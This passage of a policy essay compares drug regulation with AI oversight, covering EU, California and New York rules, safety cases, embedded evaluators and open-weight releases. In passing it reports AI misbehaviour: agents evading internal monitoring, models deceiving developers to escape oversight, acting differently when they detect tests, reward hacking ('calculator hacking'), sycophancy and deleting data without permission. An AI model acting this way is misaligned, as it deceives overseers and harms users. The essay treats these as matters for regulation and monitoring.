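Two studies report better compliance. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* found that companies had fulfilled half of 52 requirements by January 2024, typically a little over two years after approval, and that only 10% were behind schedule. The FDA had singled out these drugs as especially promising, so they may have attracted more effort.

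Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, describes research in which companies had completed 76 of 88 postmarketing trials. However, the researchers counted such trials for only 59 of the 370 drugs they examined, and the FDA has set about 300 requirements a year since 2018. They also measured whether a company finished a trial, which is an easier standard than finishing on time.

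Anyone can follow much of this in a database that the FDA updates every quarter. The agency has also reviewed a separate backlog of 1,553 older requirements and commitments every year. Its seventeenth review used data from late 2024. However, companies never submitted 101 of the 750 annual progress reports due in fiscal year 2024.

### What Congress changed in 2022

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 tightened the rules for accelerated approval. The FDA must now set the conditions for any follow-up study by the day it approves the drug. These may include the protocol, enrolment targets and a completion date. If the FDA decides that no study is necessary, it must publish its reasons.

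The FDA can also require a trial to be under way before it approves the drug. Once the drug is on sale, patients can get it from their doctor, so they have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive something else. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* therefore lists the expected effect of approval on enrolment as one factor in judging whether a trial is under way.

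Companies now report progress about every six months instead of once a year, and the FDA must publish the reports. Cooley's *FDORA Changes to the FDA Accelerated Approval Program* (2023) notes that the law also prohibits companies from neglecting a required study or failing to report on it. RAPS reported in January 2025 that the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the company does not pursue the trial diligently.

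It is too early to tell how well these changes work, since many trials that began under them are not yet due. But the logic is sound, because a regulator has the most influence over a company before approval, and the 2022 law moved part of the follow-up work into that period.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, also apply both before and after release. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

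| Duty | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | The provider describes the system's design, data and tests | The provider keeps the documents up to date and available to authorities for ten years |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | The provider writes instructions covering accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output | Deployers use the system according to the instructions |
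| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The provider builds the system to record events automatically | Providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | The provider writes a monitoring plan | The provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | None | The provider reports the incident and investigates it |

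The monitoring plan is the closest equivalent to a risk management plan. It is part of the technical documentation, so a reviewer can check it before launch. But most providers of the listed high-risk systems, including those of credit models, assess their own compliance, and no authority has to approve the plan. The Act does not require providers to publish it either. The EU's public database of high-risk systems will include details such as a system's purpose and status, but not the questions the provider has yet to answer.

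Six months of logs may not be enough. The accountant who complained in October about refusals since June would have been in time. If she had not noticed the pattern until January, the earliest records might already have been deleted. Financial law may require banks to keep records for longer, but many other deployers have no such requirement.

Article 73 generally gives a provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report once it has found a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, whereas drug law requires only a suspicion. An AI provider that does not investigate carefully may therefore miss the link that would require it to report.

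Under one provision, a provider investigating its system must inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This suits investigators well because, if providers follow the rule, the faulty version should survive long enough for someone else to test it.

The definition of a serious incident is narrower than that of an adverse event. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a bank's model refused applicants because of their ethnicity, that would be a serious incident because it would breach those laws. Wrongly refusing self-employed applicants probably would not be, because discrimination law does not usually protect people on that ground, so the provider's own monitoring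 would have to catch the error.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules on documentation, instructions and logging to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 are not in the postponed sections, so on a plain reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. But they depend on the definition of a high-risk system, which was postponed. Article 86 on explanations has the same problem. It would also be odd to require a monitoring plan as part of documentation that nobody has to write until 2027.

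### General-purpose models and their code of practice

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, came first. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

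Providers of the most capable models have further duties because those models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to send a report on the model, by the time of release, to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. The report covers the tests, the safeguards and the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The company must update it when those reasons no longer hold, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. It also agrees to monitor the model in use and to give independent evaluators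 access for that purpose.

These reports connect the two stages more closely than the Act does, because a company may have to revise the case it made at release after learning how its model behaves in use. But the full reports go only to the AI Office. Companies publish summaries where these help to manage systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive information. A company that does not sign the code can show in another way that it complies with the Act.

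Articles 91 and 92 of the Act also let the Commission escalate. It can ask a provider for documents and, if they are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The FDA's last step is work that the company must do by a certain date, whereas the Commission has to find the staff and expertise for an evaluation.

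### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report describes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It must publish a general safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days.

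SB 53 also applies to models that are never sold. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

After release, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office. These include loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, if either causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

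Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's law. The main difference is that New York's law sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, usually 15 for other serious incidents |
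| EU code of practice, models with systemic risk | The same, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |

The state laws' short deadlines are useful in an emergency, but the laws would not cover most of the faults that users discover. On a plain reading, neither law would have required OpenAI to report the sycophantic GPT-4o update or calculator hacking. A drug regulator would learn of comparable problems because its database accepts reports of any suspected harm.

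The public will also see less information about AI incidents than it does about problems with drugs. Starting in 2027, California will publish an annual summary of incident reports that doesn't identify the developers, while the FDA lets anyone download individual reports that name the product. Companies might report more frankly in confidence, but outsiders won't be able to work out whether one model has more incidents than another.

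Federal action could weaken both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a proposed national law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so displacing either law would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. Either one could remove the American incident-reporting duties without replacing them.

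### Safety cases and staged access

Some developers link the two stages in ways that no law requires. One such link is the safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company has adopted safety cases and reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

A developer can use its safety case to decide what to monitor. Suppose a company argues that a coding agent is safe because the agent rarely tries to delete data without permission, and because a second model blocks 95% of such attempts. Both claims are predictions about real use. If logs from the first month show that the second model blocks only 70%, the argument has failed, and the company should restrict the agent or find a better safeguard. This works only if the company writes down in advance which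 result would overturn its case.

Staged access gives the developer time to check such predictions before more people depend on the system. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in this way, and OpenAI did the same with its long-running model. But each company chose its own stages and could decide for itself when the evidence was good enough to move to the next one.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

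In late 2026, both companies gave outsiders a more lasting view of their work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to that of Anthropic staff. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

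OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

An assessor who stays inside a company can follow a question from pre-release review into post-deployment monitoring. In its review of Mythos 5.2, METR could see only the model's inputs and outputs and had to ask Anthropic about the rest. An embedded assessor could ask to see the training records and check two months later whether a promised safeguard was working.

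There is already some evidence that deeper access is useful. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents its staff use. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the work began, which nobody outside the company could have discovered by talking to the finished model. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to the runs of its most capable models.

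The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, though. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can compel a bank to show its records and change its conduct, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's agreement. An assessor that hopes to keep its access may also hesitate to publish embarrassing findings, even if its contract allows it to. A law could remove much of this pressure by giving assessors a right of access and letting someone other than the developer choose them.

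### A public list of unanswered questions

AI law has counterparts to many parts of drug law but lacks some of the connections that make those parts effective. In most cases, no authority has to approve an AI system before release, so a regulator cannot withhold approval until the company agrees to further work. No AI regulator has an established system like Sentinel for running its own analyses on many companies' records. Above all, neither the EU nor the two states require a developer to publish what it does not yet know about its system, how it will find out, and by when.

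Developers already write down some of this information. In its September system card, for instance, Anthropic acknowledged gaps in its behavioural audit. A reader of the card learns about the gaps but not whether anyone will close them. A public list could turn such remarks into entries like these, for an invented chatbot:

| Question at release | Evidence so far | Work due | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
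| How often does the model delete customers' data without permission? | Tests with 12 common tools | Analyse logs from business customers | 30 days after release |
| Do groups of agents break rules that a single agent follows? | 40 simulated scenarios | Monitor 1,000 tasks in limited use | Before general release |
| Do heavy users become more dependent over time? | Conversations with simulated users | Follow 5,000 volunteers | 6 months after release |

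Drug regulators' timetables would be far too slow for AI. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* examined 26 cancer medicines and found that the last deadline for follow-up work typically came almost four years after approval. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 in about ten weeks. If a duty applied only to one version, the developer could avoid the work by retiring the model before it was due. The FDA similarly releases companies from studies when they withdraw a drug. The developer should therefore have to answer any open question for the next version, unless it can show that the question no longer matters.

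Rapid releases could also make the deadlines easier to enforce. A drug company may need nothing more from the regulator once its product is on sale, but an AI developer will usually want to release another model within months. A regulator with the power to delay that release could require the overdue answers first. The EU and the two states would need new legislation for such a rule.

The list should keep the answers as well as the questions. The FDA's public database removes a requirement about a year after the agency closes it, so later readers cannot use the database to find out whether the company answered the question or the FDA dropped it.

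## Deciding at which stage a requirement belongs

A developer can answer some questions about its system before release, but others only after people start using it. A regulator that cannot tell which are which will demand evidence before anyone can produce it, or wait years for evidence that was available before release.

### Six questions to ask about a requirement

The stage at which a requirement belongs depends partly on whether a feasible sample can reveal the required fact. With 400 past applications, a bank can estimate an error rate of about 5% to within roughly two percentage points. It cannot rule out a fault that affects one application in a million, because that would take about 3 million test applications, which it doesn't have. For a fault that rare, the bank should report before launch how high the rate could be, and keep checking for the fault after launch.

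The right stage for a requirement depends partly on whether the fact it covers involves real users or institutions. The contents of the training data do not, so they can be reviewed before release. Monitoring after deployment is needed to establish whether loan officers stop reading files once they trust the score, because a short trial with a few officers gives only an early indication. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of work by the economist Joshua Gans, gives further examples of harms that are hard to assess without real deployment, including the costs of misinformation and disruption to education.

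The stage at which a requirement belongs depends partly on whether the developer can reverse the release. A bank that keeps its previous mortgage model can restore it the same day and reconsider everyone the new model refused, although some of them will already have lost the homes they wanted to buy. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them.

How bad could the harm be before anyone notices? The number of cases is roughly:

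cases before detection = failure rate × uses per day × days to detection

If a fault causes a bank to wrongly refuse 1 in 1,000 applicants, and the bank decides 2,000 applications a day and takes 30 days to notice, it will have wrongly refused 60 people, but it can correct most of those decisions. If a chatbot gives usable help with a biological weapon in 1 of every 10 million conversations, and the public has 20 million conversations with it a day, it will give such help about twice on the first day, and one instance could be enough to cause a disaster.

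A developer may train its model on the tests it expects, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test, so test results need checking against real use. Formal approval has a similar weakness. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for requiring approval before release, warns that a company might report false data or deploy a different model from the one regulators approved. The regulator therefore still has to check after release which version is running.

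The right stage for a requirement depends partly on who holds the data after deployment. If the bank runs the model itself, it has the records and a regulator can demand them. If it rents the model, its contract should give it access to the host's records. If thousands of people run copies on their own computers, nobody has a complete set of records.

A fault may be too rare for pre-release tests to find but too severe to leave for monitoring to discover after deployment. Neither stage can then provide adequate evidence, so the developer has to restrict access or withhold the system.

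### Weighing a wrong approval against a wrong delay

A regulator can err by approving a harmful system or by delaying a useful one. Suppose a new model would let a bank approve 200 more creditworthy applicants a month, and a proposed review would take six months. The delay would mean 1,200 fewer good loans. The review might catch a fault that would otherwise cause 3,000 wrongful refusals before the bank noticed. If the chance of such a fault is 5%, and the review would catch it 80% of the time, the review would prevent an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 3,000 = 120 wrongful refusals, a tenth of the number of good loans lost to the delay. The two numbers would be equal if the chance of the fault were 50%, or if the bank took ten times as long to notice it.

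A regulator that responds mainly to complaints will tend to delay models too much, because people harmed by a wrongly approved model can complain, but people who would have got a loan if a model had not been delayed never find out.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, put this choice into mathematical form. A product is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. Before release, the company pays for tests and everyone sees the results. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, although a bad product does harm in the meantime. Let q be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the product is good. The best policy has three cutoffs:

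- abandon the product before release if q falls to s;
- release it if q rises to S;
- withdraw it after release if q falls to z.

The withdrawal cutoff s, the break-even point z and the release cutoff S are probabilities that a product is good, and they satisfy s ≤ z ≤ S. Suppose the product is worth £1 million a month to society if it is good and costs £4 million a month if it is bad. If q is the probability that it is good, it breaks even when q × 1 = (1 − q) × 4, which gives q = 80%. The withdrawal cutoff is lower, perhaps 70%, because leaving the product on sale produces evidence that might show it is good. If tests are quick and cheap, the release cutoff is higher, perhaps 90%, because the company can remove more doubt before the product harms anyone. A product therefore has to meet a higher standard to enter the market than to stay on it, so a doubt that would justify another month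 of tests before launch might not justify a withdrawal afterwards.

In Henry and colleagues' model, the company would release the product at once and never withdraw it without regulation, because it earns the same profit either way. Henry and colleagues compare three remedies.

Under liability, a company pays for the harm a bad product does. If its profit equals the product's whole benefit to society, full liability leads it to the best choices. But many products also benefit people who pay the company nothing, as a vaccine protects the neighbours of those who take it. A company that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit gives up on promising products or withdraws them too early. The best level of liability is then less than the full harm.

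Under withdrawal orders, the company loses future sales but pays no damages. It will keep testing longer than it would under liability set to produce the same withdrawal cutoff. But if tests are cheap, it will also release the product on weaker evidence.

Under authorisation, the regulator sets the cutoffs for release and withdrawal, and the company decides how long to keep testing. If the benefit the company cannot capture is small, authorisation works best alongside some liability. If that benefit is large, the regulator should drop liability and lower both cutoffs to keep the company from abandoning its research.

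This result supports lenient review only where strict review would stop companies from developing useful products. Drug trials fit the result poorly, because they are strict even though drugs can greatly benefit society. Henry and colleagues suggest that research subsidies explain this, because a company whose tests are subsidised needs less encouragement from the regulator.

### A hosted model and a set of downloadable weights

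This analysis fits a hosted AI model fairly well because the model runs on the developer's servers. The developer can keep learning from users' requests and can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But the analysis assumes that the product never changes and that withdrawing it costs nothing, and neither is quite true here.

In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) find that a regulator should block an activity in advance only if it expects the activity to do more harm than good and undoing it later would be expensive enough. But a company can deliberately make undoing it expensive. The paper gives the example of Facebook, which bought WhatsApp and then began to integrate the two platforms, making a later break-up more expensive. Similarly, a bank that uses a model to assess loans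 could dismiss the staff who used to assess them, so that switching off the model would halt its lending. Requiring the bank to keep a tested fallback would prevent this, and a reviewer can check the fallback before launch.

A developer that releases downloadable weights can no longer withdraw the model and loses most of its ability to learn from use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o reversal with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights and more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b but could not remove existing copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers cannot see how people use such a model or trace misuse to its source. This admission is notable because the Chinese developer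 Z.AI, which publishes model weights itself, helped write the framework.

If nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has given it away, a mistaken release goes on doing harm, so the standard for release should be higher than for a comparable hosted model. Taken literally, the results of Henry and colleagues would favour leniency, because they recommend dropping liability and lowering the standard when a developer captures little of the benefit, as it does when it gives its model away. But they assume that someone can withdraw a bad product.

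Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, analyses how much reversibility matters when only real use can reveal a harm. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 35% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 30 in each period. The expected result for one period is 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −0.5. If a regulator can reverse the release, releasing the technology to everyone is still worthwhile. The first period shows whether it is harmful, and the second brings 10 in the 65% of cases where it is not:

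−0.5 + 0.65 × 10 = 6

If the regulator cannot reverse the release, the expected total is −0.5 for each period, or −1.

A partial release can still help. Suppose a share x of the population receives the technology first and keeps it even if harm appears. If the technology is harmful, the harm appears in the first period with probability x. If no harm appears, everyone else then receives the technology. On Gans's assumptions, the expected total is −0.5 + 6.5x − 7x², which peaks at about 1 when x is about 46%. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) also concludes that adoption should be gradual while society learns about the risks.

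A developer can release a model in stages by hosting it first and publishing the weights later. Once the weights are published, the developer can't limit them to part of the population, because anyone who downloads them can pass them on. Casper and colleagues include this kind of staged deployment among the safeguards that need more research, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

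Hosting a model for a period will not show what happens when people modify it. Users can switch off its filters, and Tse and colleagues note that even well-meant further training can weaken its safeguards. The review before publication should therefore cover altered copies, with testers trying to remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers of open-weight models respond to dangerous capabilities earlier than developers of hosted models.

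Publishing a model's weights makes one transparency duty, searching for dangerous mechanisms, easier to meet after release. Outside researchers can inspect the model's internals, which hosted services seldom allow, so many more people can join the search. However, they may find a fault that nobody can remove from every copy.

Developers sometimes defend publishing a model by pointing to what is already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the relevant measure "marginal risk", the risk a release adds to that from existing models and other technologies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model in a test of practical biological knowledge. Other open models of the time did about as well, so by this measure its release added little risk.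 But if each developer compares its model only with the last one published, small additions can add up to a large risk that no reviewer would have accepted in a single release.

### Ten requirements and their stages

The allocation below is an original judgement based on the six questions, not a summary of any law or study. It assumes a hosted system. "Drift" means a gradual change in performance as users, data or surroundings change.

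| Requirement | Earliest useful check | What to prepare before release | What should trigger a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training documentation | Before release | Data sources, filters and version history | Further training or new data |
| Inspection of internals | Before release, as a partial search | Access to weights, a list of mechanisms sought, results on planted faults | New weights, a better method or an unexplained incident |
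| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Before anyone outside the test team has access | Versions without safeguards, and a result that would stop release | A more capable version or new tools |
| Faithfulness of explanations | Before release, on past and planted cases | Secret test cases and a pass mark | A new model, or a stated reason that fails when the case is rerun |
| Logging | Before release, in a trial run | Version identifiers, retention periods and access rights | A case that nobody can reconstruct |
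| User understanding | Before release, with intended users, and again once they are used to the system | Cases with known errors | A new screen, a heavier workload or fewer errors caught |
| Rare failures | Before release as an upper limit or forecast; the actual rate only in use | The limit, the forecast and the graders behind it | A rate above the limit, or one severe case |
| Reasons for one decision | After the decision | Saved data, the model version and a way to appeal | A run of successful appeals |
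| Drift | After release | Baseline results and alert thresholds | A crossed threshold or a new group of users |
| Explanation of an incident | After the incident | Full records and a copy of each version | A cause that other versions may share |

For the last three rows, a reviewer can check only the developer's preparations before release. These deserve close attention because a developer can easily save money on them, and customers won't notice that logs are missing until something goes wrong.

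The framework for medical AI devices in *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* makes a similar division. It places usability studies in the building phase, randomised trials at launch, and surveillance afterwards, as medical practice and patient populations change.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer carry out the duties in the table that require logs. Those duties would have to pass to whoever runs the copy. A bank that runs the model on its own servers can record versions, watch for drift and explain incidents, but a hobbyist with the same model probably won't. A regulator could enforce these duties against organisations that make important decisions about people, without trying to monitor every copy.

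Triggers are better than a fixed calendar because a developer may change its system many times a year. If each change required a complete review, the developer might put off useful repairs. After a change, the developer should repeat only the tests whose results it could affect.

Alert thresholds need to be set with false alarms in mind. Suppose a bank refuses 30% of self-employed applicants at launch and sets an alert for a monthly refusal rate of 35%. With 400 such applicants a month, chance alone would set off the alert in roughly one month in 70. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in six. The bank might accept that if the alert leads only to a check of some files, but not if it automatically suspends lending.

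### Should regulators put more weight on review or on monitoring?

Supporters of heavier pre-release review point first to irreversible harm. They also have reason to doubt that the threat of later penalties will make developers careful. Suppose a company expects £500 million in profit from a release that might cause £10 billion of damage. If it puts the chance of damage at 1%, it expects to pay £100 million and goes ahead. A regulator that puts the chance at 10% expects £1 billion of damage and would stop the release.

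*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that liability for actual damage fails when developers are too optimistic in this way. It works even less well if the company could not pay £10 billion. The paper recommends that regulators require a limited release whenever the risk is uncertain enough, then use the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. If a release is irreversible, the regulator can only allow it or forbid it.

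The analysis uses the regulator's beliefs about the risk to evaluate the outcome. If the regulator is too pessimistic, compulsory trials will hold back useful systems. The proposal also supports post-deployment monitoring as much as pre-release review, because the decisive evidence comes from real users.

Even well-designed penalties can discourage a company from looking for harm in advance. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) considers a regulator that can act only once a product is on sale. If the expected harm is moderate, the efficient regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so revealing the harm only exposes the company to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product when the harm is unknown and takes all the profit in fines when the harm is known. In either case, the company gains nothing by investigating.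 A duty to test before release would require it to investigate anyway.

However, Figueroa and colleagues assume that the company cannot easily modify its product. A software developer can often repair a fault it finds, which gives it a reason to look. Their argument is therefore strongest for downloadable weights, because the developer can no longer repair every copy after publishing them.

The first argument for heavier monitoring is that tests have a poor record. Developers' own tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o, most of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 and the reckless behaviour of Mythos 5 in a simulated network. A longer review with the same tests would have missed them too. Long reviews are also poorly suited to products that change quickly. If a developer replaces a model after ten weeks, a six-month review will end long after the model has been replaced.

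Gans adds that when a harm shows up only in real use, a regulator learns nothing about it by waiting. In another paper, Gans finds that after-the-fact remedies such as liability work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Much of the technology for monitoring already exists. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use, and finds that 15 rely on technology that major providers already run commercially.

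Gans assumes that harm becomes more visible as more people use a system, but this is not always true. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations showed that users may give good ratings to conversations that risk distorting their judgement. Monitoring also depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the system. *Beyond Training* found none of its 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state running a model itself.

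A short review followed by close monitoring is reasonable for a hosted loan model if the bank can return to its old process and correct wrongful refusals. Heavier review is much easier to justify when a model could help someone build a weapon, or when nobody can recall its weights. Monitoring offers so little protection in those cases that a developer should need stronger evidence before release, even though the tests are no better.

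### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

An AI system, unlike a drug, changes with updates, so its approval has to cover a particular version or specify in advance which changes the developer may make without another review.

A drug's stated use determines whom to enrol in a trial and what to measure. A chatbot has no such stated use. A reviewer can test its dangerous capabilities and most common uses, but a bank that builds a lending assistant on it will have to test that use itself.

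And because a language model may recognise a test, a good trial result is weaker evidence for a model than for a medicine.

When many companies use the same AI model, a single fault can also affect all of them at once. Suppose 50 banks use separate loan models, and each model has an independent 1% chance of developing a serious fault this year. On average, 0.5 banks will have a faulty model, and an applicant refused by one can almost certainly find another bank with a sound model. If all 50 banks share one model with the same 1% risk, the average is still 0.5, but there is now a 1% chance that no bank has a sound model. Tse and colleagues warn of such correlated failures when many products depend on a few open models. A company that hosts its model can repair it for every user at once, but a repair to an open model helps only those who install it.

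Drug safety databases were not designed to detect a fault that many products share. If every bank's model has the same fault, comparing one bank's reports with another's will reveal nothing unusual. Regulators should therefore know which products share a model. Developers can also send each update to a small group of users first, so that a new fault does not reach everyone on the same day.

An AI system is in some respects easier to investigate than a drug, because investigators can copy it, rerun it and inspect its internals. A regulator can also replay an old incident on a new version before release.

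About seven years passed between the first recognised case of a dangerous heart rhythm from terfenadine and the experiments that showed how the drug blocked a channel in the heart. For a serious AI incident, a regulator could reasonably expect a tested explanation within weeks, provided the developer had kept the records and the version of the system involved.
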